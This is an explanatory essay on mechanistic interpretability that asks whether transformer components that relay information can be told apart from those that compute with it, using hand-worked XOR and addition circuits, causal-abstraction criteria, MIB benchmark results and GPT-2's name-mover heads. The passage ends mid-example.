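# Whether relaying and computing can be separated in residual-stream networks

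## What relaying and computing mean in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these parts to try to recover the algorithm that a trained network follows. They often describe some parts as relaying information and others as computing with it. It is hard to tell whether the two roles can be separated, because the field's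 standard experiment often gives the same result for both.

A model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the usual test, described in *PatchLens* (2026), researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save the activation at one layer and position, and insert it into the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was sufficient to change the answer. But this result doesn't show whether the component that produced the activation looked up the city itself or passed along "Paris" from an earlier component.

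### One layer, written out

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer, and $N$ for normalisation, a rescaling that precedes every read. In slightly different notation, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layer as two additions:

$$m_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, N(x_j)$$

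$$x_i^{\text{next}} = m_i + W_{\text{out}}\; g\big(W_{\text{in}}\, N(m_i)\big)$$

The upper line is attention. For each head $h$, $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that the head at position $i$ puts on position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ is the head's OV map, which does not depend on the input. The lower line is the MLP, where $g$ is a non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

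A head therefore has two parts, an attention pattern and an OV map. The QK circuit computes the attention pattern, which is the set of weights $a^h_{ij}$. It projects the stream at $i$ into a query and the stream at each $j$ into a key, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and uses the softmax function to convert these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The pattern determines which positions the head reads from, and the OV map determines what it writes given what it has read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the two as completely separable.

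Small numbers make the consequence plain. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, with $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$, and leave normalisation out. A head at position 3 puts weight 0.75 on position 1 and 0.25 on position 2. Its OV map sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The head then writes

$$0.75\,(0,2) + 0.25\,(1,0) = (0.25,\ 1.5).$$

If $x_1$ doubles to $(2,0)$ and the attention weights stay fixed, position 1's contribution doubles, position 2's stays the same, and the head writes $(0.25, 3)$. So with a fixed attention pattern, the head's output is a weighted sum of linear maps, one for each position it reads.

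A head is no longer linear once its attention pattern can change with the input. If a position's score is $\ln 3$ times its first coordinate, the weights start at exactly 0.75 and 0.25. Doubling $x_1$ then shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1, and the head writes $(0.1, 3.6)$. Apart from normalisation, any non-linearity in a head comes from how its attention weights depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues therefore record every attention pattern in one run and impose those patterns on another. In a model made only of attention heads, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

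An MLP can detect conjunctions because $g$ stays non-linear even when every attention pattern is frozen. For example, suppose $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a neuron with activation $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$ gives 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A head with a fixed pattern cannot do this, because a linear map that gives zero for $p$ alone and for $q$ alone also gives zero for the two together.

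Normalisation adds another, milder non-linearity. LayerNorm, the common version, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division makes each component's contribution depend on the others' outputs, where otherwise they would add independently. If one component writes $(3,0)$ to an otherwise empty stream, a later component that divides by the vector's length receives $(1,0)$. If a second component adds $(0,4)$, the length rises to 5 and the first component's contribution falls to $(0.6,0)$, although its own output has not changed.

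### Patching a component and patching a path

The experiment in the Colosseum example is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one key fact, and an activation to replace, such as the output of one MLP. They run the model on the source prompt and save that activation, then run it on the destination prompt with the saved activation in place of the original. They measure how far the logits move between the two candidate answers, and repeat the process for every other component of interest.

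The two directions of swapping test different things. Denoising inserts an activation from a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, into a run on a corrupted prompt to find which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one to find which activations are necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies the embedding of "Nobel" (its initial vector) to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together by raising the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, since restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing. Restoring the neuron alone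 is enough because its saved activation was computed from clean inputs.

Here the layer 1 neuron combines two words. If it still combined them but wrote the result in a direction that the final readout ignores, a layer 2 neuron could copy that result into the "Prize" direction. Denoising either neuron would then restore "Prize", and noising either would destroy it, so patching them one at a time could not distinguish the neuron that combines the words from the one that copies the result. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general complaint that a module that looks critical in activation space may only aggregate or amplify signals from upstream. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) points out that the standard swap cannot distinguish forwarding from combining when both give the same string.

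Path patching narrows the intervention from a whole component to one route out of it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, devised it for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, to separate a head's direct effect on a target from effects that pass through other heads. The researcher first runs the model on an original prompt and an altered one, saving the activations from both. The researcher then reruns the original prompt with the chosen head's output taken from the altered run and the other heads held at their original outputs, so that the change can reach the target only through the residual stream and the MLPs. In a final run, the researcher gives the target the input it received in that restricted run and lets everything after it recompute. When applied to the direct route from each head to the logits, the method identified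 a handful of heads in the final layers, including the "name movers", which copy names from earlier in the sentence.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Their smallest example is a residual network with two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Its input reaches the output by four paths, and giving each path its own copy of the input yields

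$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. Changing $x_3$ alone tests whether $f_1$ makes use of what $f_0$ wrote.

Such experiments show which parts of a network depend on which others. In the two-neuron version of the "Nobel Peace" circuit, path patching would show that the layer 2 neuron depends on the layer 1 neuron and on nothing else that matters. This rules out the layer 2 neuron combining several inputs, but it could still be transforming the one it receives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that finding which parts of a network matter "does not consider what computations they perform".

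### Where the division comes from, and what "compute" means

The vocabulary for relaying comes mostly from Elhage and colleagues, who call the residual stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream may have hundreds or tens of thousands, so two heads can easily use it without interfering. What a head writes stays in the stream until another component deletes it. They describe moving information as a head's fundamental action. *Talking Heads* later found some support for the channel view in trained language models, where components write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read.

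Elhage and colleagues did not establish the usual further claim that MLPs process what attention delivers. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called their poor understanding of MLPs a major weakness of the work. The claim rests largely on the algebra of the layer, in which an MLP applies a non-linear function at each position without access to the others. Ferrando and colleagues also report an interpretation of the MLP as a key-value memory, in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output weights supply the associated vector. The algebra guarantees that an MLP cannot carry information between positions, but whether heads only carry information and whether MLPs always compute depend on what "compute" means.

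The word has at least three uses. It can mean applying a non-linear function, or combining several inputs into one result, or producing the value of a named variable, a quantity such as "the sum" in a proposed description of the algorithm. A hand-made circuit for carrying in addition pulls these apart. Given "7 + 5 =", one coordinate of the stream holds 7 at the position of the first digit and 5 at the position of the second. A head at the equals sign puts weight ½ on each digit, and its OV map doubles the coordinate, so it writes 12. An MLP at the equals sign takes that total $s$ and returns

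$$\text{ReLU}(s - 9) - \text{ReLU}(s - 10),$$

which is 1 for whole-number totals of 10 or more and 0 for smaller ones.

If computing requires a non-linear function, the MLP computes and the head only relays. If it requires combining inputs, the head computes because it combines two digits, and the MLP only relays because it works from a single number. On the named-variable reading, the answer depends on which variables the description names. If it names only "the carry", the MLP computes and the head just gathers the inputs. If it also names "the sum", the head computes too.

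The non-linear reading is easy to apply, but it comes close to making the division true by definition, and it excludes addition as a computation. The combining reading counts nearly everything as computing, because nearly every component reads a vector to which many others have contributed. Producing a named variable is the most useful of the three readings for experiments, because researchers can swap the variable's value and compare the network's output with what the proposed algorithm predicts, a procedure known as an interchange intervention. On this reading, a component relays a value when it passes on what a single earlier site (a layer, a token position and perhaps a subspace) already fixes, and computes a value when it produces one that no single earlier site fixes. In the carry circuit, the two digits together fix the carry from the start, but neither digit's position fixes it alone.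 "Fixes" can be defined more or less strictly, using at least four defensible criteria that do not always agree.

### Three sources of difficulty

OV maps often transform what they carry. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that, at the fragment "R", attend back to the whole name " Ralph" and raise the logit for "alph". The head's output differs from its input but is completely determined by the earlier token. They tried to detect copying from the eigenvalues of the matrix that leads from the attended token to the logits, where a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. But a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of a token it reads, and in slightly larger models some heads carried a blend of gender, number and tense rather than any particular word.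 A definition of relaying has to allow some recoding, but if it allows all recoding, every linear map counts as a relay.

Results also build up over several layers. When a head takes its values from what an earlier head wrote, the two OV maps multiply into one, so the pair behaves like a single head and still only moves information. When the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries or keys, it changes where the later head looks, and the pair can't be reduced to one head in this way. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on this second kind of composition. An earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses those marks to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. MLPs in several layers can also contribute to one result. On the task that Wang and colleagues studied, GPT-2 small still did well when any single MLP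 except the first was knocked out, but failed when all the later ones were knocked out together. The later MLPs may build the result in stages or duplicate one another, and the knockouts don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Because components share the residual stream, patching the whole stream at one position replaces everything earlier components have written there, including information the experimenter did not mean to change. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 times as many neurons in earlier layers as there are dimensions in the stream. Some heads and neurons seem to clear space by writing the negative of what they read. Even copying heads read a mixture of information from the stream. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested hypotheses about induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, scoring each from 0 per cent (no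 better than assuming the heads don't matter) to 100 per cent (matching the model's original loss on every example). The hypothesis that the heads copy information directly from the token's embedding scored 64.1 per cent. The score rose to 86.2 per cent when the hypothesis also included what the first layer's heads had added at that position from that same token.

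## A small network worked by hand, and four criteria for when a value is determined

To ask whether a site fixes a variable's value, researchers first need a precise way to pair an algorithm's variables with parts of a network. Causal abstraction provides one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory and treats many interpretability methods, including activation patching and path patching, as special cases.

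### Swapping a variable in two models at once

The theory compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of others. One is the network, with activations as its variables and the layer equations as its rules. The other, the high-level model, is the proposed algorithm. An alignment map links them by assigning each high-level variable a group of activations and a function that computes the variable's value from those activations.

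The algorithm describes the network exactly if two routes always give the same result. On one route, the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. On the other, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. In notation close to that of Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, this is

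$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm, and $\tau$, $\omega$ and $\delta$ translate states, interventions and inputs.

Researchers mostly test this with interchange interventions. They take a base input and a source input, and run the base with one variable set to its value on the source. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with two-digit addition. The base is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source is 30 + 47, where it is 0. If the algorithm runs on the base with the source's carry, it returns 32 instead of 42. The researcher then swaps the activations that supposedly hold the carry and checks whether the network also outputs 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the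 network's output matches the algorithm's.

Single neurons rarely match single concepts, so the swap usually replaces a subspace. Let $R$ be a matrix whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors spanning that subspace, and let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the states of the site on the base and the source. The new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

Suppose the site has two coordinates and the quantity of interest lies along the diagonal. With base state $(1,3)$ and source state $(5,1)$, the swap gives $(2,4)$. The new state has the source's total, 6, and keeps the base's difference between the coordinates, 2. Swapping only the first coordinate would give $(5,3)$, and swapping only the second would give $(1,1)$, neither of which has a total of 6.

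Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $R$, starting from random directions at a site the researcher chooses. For each training pair, the algorithm supplies the answer that should follow the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ to bring the network's answers after the swap as close as possible to those targets, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The score depends only on the final answers. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the algorithm's inner variables and rules affect the comparison only through the output they produce under the swap.

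### XOR, followed by a copy

The network below is an invented example, small enough to check by hand. It has four positions, uses one coordinate of the residual stream, and has no normalisation. Positions 1 and 2 hold bits $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and positions 3 and 4 start at zero. The variable is $z = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The network's output is at position 4.

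In layer 1, a head at position 3 puts weight ½ on each of positions 1 and 2, and its OV map doubles what it reads. Position 3 therefore receives $s = a + b$. The layer 1 MLP then adds $-2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ to the same coordinate, which now holds $z$. The MLP adds nothing at the other positions, where the coordinate never exceeds 1. In layer 2, a head at position 4 attends to position 3 and copies the coordinate's value to position 4.

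| $a$ | $b$ | Position 3 after the head ($s$) | MLP adds | Position 3 after the MLP | Position 4 after the copy | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example idealises attention, since softmax gives every position some weight, but the error can be very small. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into transformer weights, bounds this error for a head that should read a single position. With $n$ positions and a winning score at least $\gamma$ ahead of the rest, the total error in the attention weights is at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$. For four positions and a lead of 10, that is less than 0.0004.

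The MLP outputs −2 when both bits are 1 and 0 on the other three inputs, so its output alone is not $z$. The value $z$ appears in the stream, as the sum of what the head and the MLP have written. If a researcher swaps only the MLP's output, the network's answer matches the source's $z$ in only 6 of the 16 possible pairs. In another 6, the answer is a number such as 2 or −1, which is never a value of $z$. A component in a residual-stream network can therefore complete a value without writing that value itself, and the place to look for the value is the stream.

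### Four meanings of "fixes"

Write $h(x)$ for the state of a site on input $x$, and $z(x)$ for the variable's value on that input.

The *information criterion* holds if some function of the state, however complicated, gives $z(x)$ on every input. This means that two inputs with different values of $z$ never produce the same state. Position 3 meets the criterion once the head has computed the sum $s$, because $s = 0$, 1 and 2 correspond to $z = 0$, 1 and 0. Position 1 alone does not meet it, because $a = 0$ is compatible with both values of $z$. The criterion's main advantage is that it assumes nothing about what later components can read. But the function may have to do a lot of computation, and in this example it does the same computation that the MLP does next.

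A stricter test is the *linear readout criterion*, which allows only a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, with a threshold if $z$ is a bit. Position 3 fails this test before the MLP acts. Before any threshold is applied, the readout's value at $s = 1$ is halfway between its values at $s = 0$ and $s = 2$, so it can't be above the threshold at $s = 1$ and below it at both $s = 0$ and $s = 2$. After the MLP acts, the coordinate is $z$ itself, so position 3 passes. Linear readouts matter because OV maps, the final readout matrix and an MLP's input weights are all linear, so, normalisation aside, any of them can directly read a value that meets this criterion.

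A linear readout can still recover a property that the network never uses. Muratore and Mathis distinguish properties that are present in the activations from those on which the output depends. Some indirect evidence suggests that this distinction matters in practice. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on unfamiliar kinds of input. Their best method used features located by interchange interventions and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier baselines, which included linear probes.

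The *swap criterion* concerns how the network uses a state. It holds if putting the source's state into the base run always makes the network behave as the algorithm does when given the source's $z$, which means an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. At position 3, all 16 pairs succeed immediately after the head, because the MLP turns the transplanted $s$ into the right $z$. At position 1, only 8 succeed, because the swap brings in the source's $a$ but leaves the base's $b$ in place.

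If every swap succeeds at a site, the site must also meet the information criterion for $z$. With the base held fixed, the network's answer depends only on the transplanted state. That answer is the source's $z$, so the state must determine $z$. This argument requires the output to reveal the variable, so it fails for $s$, because the algorithm gives the same answer for $s = 0$ and $s = 2$. Swaps after the MLP also succeed 100 per cent of the time for $s$, even though the state no longer distinguishes 0 from 2.

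DAS would score 100 per cent for $z$ at position 3 before the MLP, even though no linear readout works there. The matrix $R$ determines which directions the researcher swaps but does not constrain how the values are arranged along them, so a successful linear swap is not evidence of a linear code.

The last criterion, the *merging criterion*, holds if inputs with the same $z$ always leave the site in the same state. It fails after the head, where $(0,0)$ gives 0 and $(1,1)$ gives 2, although $z$ is 0 for both. It holds after the MLP, which maps both to 0. A site with the same state for every input, such as position 3 before the head writes to it, meets the criterion trivially, so merging only counts where the information criterion also holds. When both hold, each value of $z$ has exactly one state.

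Causal abstraction does not require merging. Its alignment function may send several states to one value, such as both $s = 0$ and $s = 2$ to $z = 0$. The researcher's function then performs the last step of XOR instead of the network. Researchers have to limit what these functions can do, since there is a proof that unrestricted ones can fit any algorithm.

| Site | Information | Linear readout | Swap | Merging |
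|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 or position 2 alone | no | no | no | no |
| Positions 1 and 2 together, before the head reads them | yes | no | yes | no |
| Position 3 after the head | yes | no | yes | no |
| Position 3 after the MLP | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position 4 after the copy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Why the size of the site matters

The two input positions taken together get the same results as position 3 after the head. Under the information and swap criteria, the head makes a difference only if a site must lie within a single position. If a site may span several positions, the input already determines $z$, so no component computes it.

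Pîslar and colleagues encountered this in a trained network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10, until it solved the task perfectly. At each layer, they used DAS to look for several candidate variables in a 256-dimensional subspace of the stream across all token positions. Swapping the full total gave a perfect score at every layer, including the earliest. They call that model of the computation trivial, because its perfect score shows only that the subspace carries everything the output depends on.

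Their other variables were more informative. Up to layer 4, they could swap $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately, so the network had not yet added them. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, the partial sums had intermediate scores that changed gradually, and $X + Y$ scored higher than $X + Z$ or $Y + Z$. Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because the model has access to $X$ while processing $Y$, but not yet to $Z$.

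The same approach works on the XOR network. Before the head reads its inputs, swapping position 1 transfers $a$ alone in all 16 pairs. After it reads them, swapping $s$ transfers both $a$ and $b$, so the output matches a swap of $a$ alone in only 8 of the 16. When researchers can no longer swap the inputs separately, they know the network has stopped using them separately. In GPT-2 small, this happened over several layers, so it would be hard to name one layer that computes the sum.

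### If the MLP writes in a fresh direction

In the network above, the MLP partly overwrites $s$. Suppose instead that it leaves $s$ alone and writes

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1)$$

into a second coordinate, which was zero until then. On the four inputs, in the order of the table, position 3 now holds $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. The layer 2 head copies only the second coordinate. The network gives the same answers as before, but some of the verdicts change.

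The second coordinate on its own meets all four criteria. The first coordinate still holds $s$, so it still fixes $z$ in the information sense. It passed the swap test one step earlier with the same contents, but it now fails because nothing after the MLP reads it. After a swap at this point, the output keeps the base's $z$, which matches the source's only by coincidence, in 8 of 16 pairs.

Position 3 as a whole passes the information, readout and swap tests but fails the merging test, because $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are different states with the same $z$. Position 4, after the copy, is the earliest whole position to pass all four. So anyone who applies the merging criterion to whole positions would have to conclude that the copying head computes $z$, simply because it does not copy $s$. This is a poor use of "computes", and it would be common in trained networks, where a position's stream carries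 many quantities at once.

The merging criterion therefore makes sense only for a stated subspace. Choosing a subspace is risky because, as Muratore and Mathis note, a swap can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

### Relay and compute, defined relative to a variable and a criterion

A claim that a component computes something has to specify the variable, the criterion and the sites that count. For most of the cases that follow, a reasonable choice of sites is the subspaces of the stream at one position. With those choices made:

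- A component *computes* a variable if the criterion holds at the site it writes to once it has written, and holds at no earlier site.
- A component *relays* a variable if the criterion already holds at an earlier site that it reads from, and also holds at the site it writes to.

Under the information or swap criterion, the summing head in the XOR network computes $z$, and the MLP relays it in a different form. Under the linear readout or merging criterion, the head only gathers $a$ and $b$, and the MLP computes $z$. The copying head is a relay under all four criteria. The results are the same for the fresh-direction version, provided the sites are subspaces.

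The disagreement is specific to $z$. As with the sum in the carry circuit, the head computes $s$ under every criterion.

The swap criterion gives the best evidence of the four that the network uses a value, but little evidence of how much more computation the value needs. Linear readout and merging are better for judging whether that computation is finished. The claim that a component computes a variable is strongest when all four criteria start to hold at that component. In trained networks, each criterion will usually hold to some degree, so the claim also needs a threshold, such as the accuracy at which a swap counts as successful.

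### Networks in which each coordinate is set once

Transformers written by hand often avoid much of this ambiguity. According to Yang and colleagues, when the stream does not need to be narrow, the usual convention is that each layer adds only to coordinates that are still zero. The transformer then resembles a simple program without loops, in that it sets each coordinate exactly once and every later layer can read the result.

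XOR is easy to write in this style. Two heads copy $a$ and $b$ into the first and second coordinates of position 3, and the MLP writes

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

into the third. This follows from a general recipe that Yang and colleagues give for any yes-or-no function of $m$ bits. The recipe uses $2^m$ neurons, each of which is active on just one of the possible inputs, and gives each neuron an output weight equal to the function's value on that input. For XOR, only two of the four neurons have a non-zero output weight, and they are the two terms above.

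If we treat each coordinate as a separate site, all four criteria give the same result. The coordinates for $a$ and $b$ fail every test, and the coordinate for $z$ passes every test once the MLP has written to it, so the MLP computes $z$. But whether the criteria match depends on the choice of sites, because the first two coordinates, taken as a pair, meet the information and swap criteria as soon as the heads have filled them. The set-once convention provides a list of sites, one for each line of the program, which a trained network lacks.

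Even hand-written transformers don't have to follow the convention. Yang and colleagues also show how an MLP can cancel the value already in the stream. Because $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$, extra neurons can compute the two terms and subtract their difference, so the layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. A coordinate can then hold one variable before a layer and another after it. Training doesn't impose either arrangement, but Elhage and colleagues observed neurons in trained models that seem to clear space, which suggests that overwriting happens there too.

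### How benchmarks and search methods choose a site

The main public test of methods for locating variables is one track of MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark introduced by Mueller and colleagues. Entrants supply a location in the model, an invertible function that maps the activation vector there to a set of features, and the features that supposedly hold the variable. On most tasks, the benchmark scores entries by interchange intervention accuracy.

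For their own baselines on most tasks, Mueller and colleagues searched every layer at a few hand-picked token positions. In two-digit addition, these were the last tokens of the prompt and of the second number. In multiple-choice questions, they were the last token and the letter of the correct option. At each layer they kept the position with the highest score, and they reported both the best layer and the average over layers. On Wang and colleagues' name-completion task, they considered only attention heads that the original work had identified.

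The multiple-choice results depend on which subspace is swapped. The proposed algorithm first finds the correct option's place in the list and then looks up its letter. On Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, swapping the entire activation vector at the best layer transferred the answer letter 100 per cent of the time, but the option's place only 77 per cent of the time. DAS raised the figure for place to 93 per cent at the best layer, and from 44 to 77 per cent on average over layers. Swapping the entire vector can't separate the two variables because it contains both.

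Mueller and colleagues had much less success with the carry in addition. DAS reached 65 per cent at its best layer in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, and the Gemma-2 results were at chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. The XOR example suggests that a non-linear code would not in itself lower the score, since $s$ passes every swap. DAS would have difficulty if no linear subspace separated the carry from everything else.

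MIB's scores are good evidence about whether researchers can swap a variable somewhere in a model, but weaker evidence about which component computes it. A best-layer score comes from the layer where swaps work best, which may be well after the first layer where they work. In the XOR network, such a search would find three sites with perfect scores: position 3 after the head, position 3 after the MLP, and position 4 after the copy. To assign the computation to a component, a researcher would need the scores at every layer and a second criterion to separate $s$ from $z$.

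Later work has mostly improved the search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on MIB. The one team that entered this track made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Non-linear projections can raise the score, but they also let the researcher's function do more of the computing. Muratore and Mathis keep to linear maps for a similar reason, arguing that a successful alignment establishes less when the map is non-linear.

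Muratore and Mathis also describe how methods have automated choices that researchers used to make by hand. DAS learned the subspace, a later version also learned its number of dimensions, and another method automated the search over token positions. With their own method, researchers don't have to write out a full algorithm. They list the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and the method reads the expected answer from the model. For the carry, the list contains the sum with the carry and the sum without it. On MIB, the method does about as well as supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training.

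Finding the location still takes a lot of computation, because DAS may need a separate training run for each candidate site. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, reduce this computation by comparing effects first. They record how the algorithm's output changes when they swap each of its variables, and how the network's output changes when they swap each candidate site. They then match variables to sites with optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections with the least total mismatch. The search starts with whole tokens or layers, then moves to subspaces within the best ones. When they used it to choose sites for DAS, accuracy stayed close to that of a full search, while running time fell by a factor of about 20 on MIB's multiple-choice task and 3.6 on binary addition in a small recurrent network.

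Chang and colleagues caution that a successful swap does not provide a map from the network's states to the variable's values, and that a high score does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. The XOR network shows that a method that matches sites by their effects on the output can also have no basis for choosing between them, because swapping $s$, swapping $z$ after the MLP, and swapping the copy at position 4 all change the output in the same way on every pair of inputs.

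## Name movers: heads that copy what other heads have selected

GPT-2 small contains a well-studied circuit that seems cleanly divided between heads that select a name and heads that copy it. Wang and colleagues found it by studying indirect object identification, the task of continuing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time. The difference between the two logits averaged 3.56, and most experiments on the circuit measure changes in this logit difference.

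### The circuit on one sentence

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Heads | Position they write to | What they attend to | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | a mark that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
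| Induction | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | "to" | mostly one or both names | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition in different ways. A duplicate-token head at the second "John" attends directly to the first. An induction head there attends to "went", the word after the first "John", because a previous-token head has copied information about "John" to that position. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) copy the result to "to", where the model has to predict the next word. This changes the queries of the name movers there, which then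 attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this as part of a more general behaviour. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) attends to a word in the text that earlier layers already predict will come next, and lowers that word's logit. This reduces overconfident copying. When everything the head does except this suppression was removed, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained. In the name task, the negative heads respond to a prediction of "Mary" that is already in the stream, so their behaviour depends entirely on the name movers.

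Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only after knocking out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by just 5 per cent because these other heads had taken over the copying.

### How path patching established the order

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output, using path patching at each step. They replaced a head's output along one path with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured the change in the logit difference.

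They first patched the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, so these were the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found that four heads mattered, the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). The most important input to these heads was their values, which they traced back to the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". Finally, they traced the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads.

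The circuit on its own reached 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also did not study what the MLPs contribute. Their account of the main heads is well supported, but it leaves out some of the mechanism.

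### Do the name movers copy?

The copying score tests a head's OV map separately from its attention pattern. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended to that name alone. They converted the result to logits and checked how often the name was among the top five tokens. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix first, and the score was 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

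In ordinary runs, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). The OV map recodes the name somewhat, from "this word is Mary" to "the next word is Mary", but the result depends on the name the head reads, which is fixed at the name's position from the start. A name mover is therefore close to a pure relay of *the name's identity*.

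The verdict changes if the variable is *the answer*, meaning the name the model should output. The answer can't be determined at "Mary", because the repeated name comes later and GPT-2's attention can't reach later tokens. "To" comes after the repeated name, but the answer doesn't seem to be usable there until the name movers have acted. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, swapped the residual stream at each layer and position between sentences that differed only in their names. The stream at "to" became the site of the prediction only by layers 10 and 11, which fits name movers in layers 9 and 10.

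If sites are single positions, the swap criterion implies that the name movers compute the answer. The information criterion might give an earlier site, since other heads could write some information about both names at "to" that a complicated enough function could decode.

### How selection can compute

A head can compute by copying, as a small example shows. Suppose position 1 holds a bit $b$, position 2 holds its opposite, $1-b$, and position 3 holds another bit, $a$. A head at position 3 forms its query from $a$, so that it attends to position 1 when $a = 0$ and to position 2 when $a = 1$. Its OV map copies whatever it reads into an empty coordinate.

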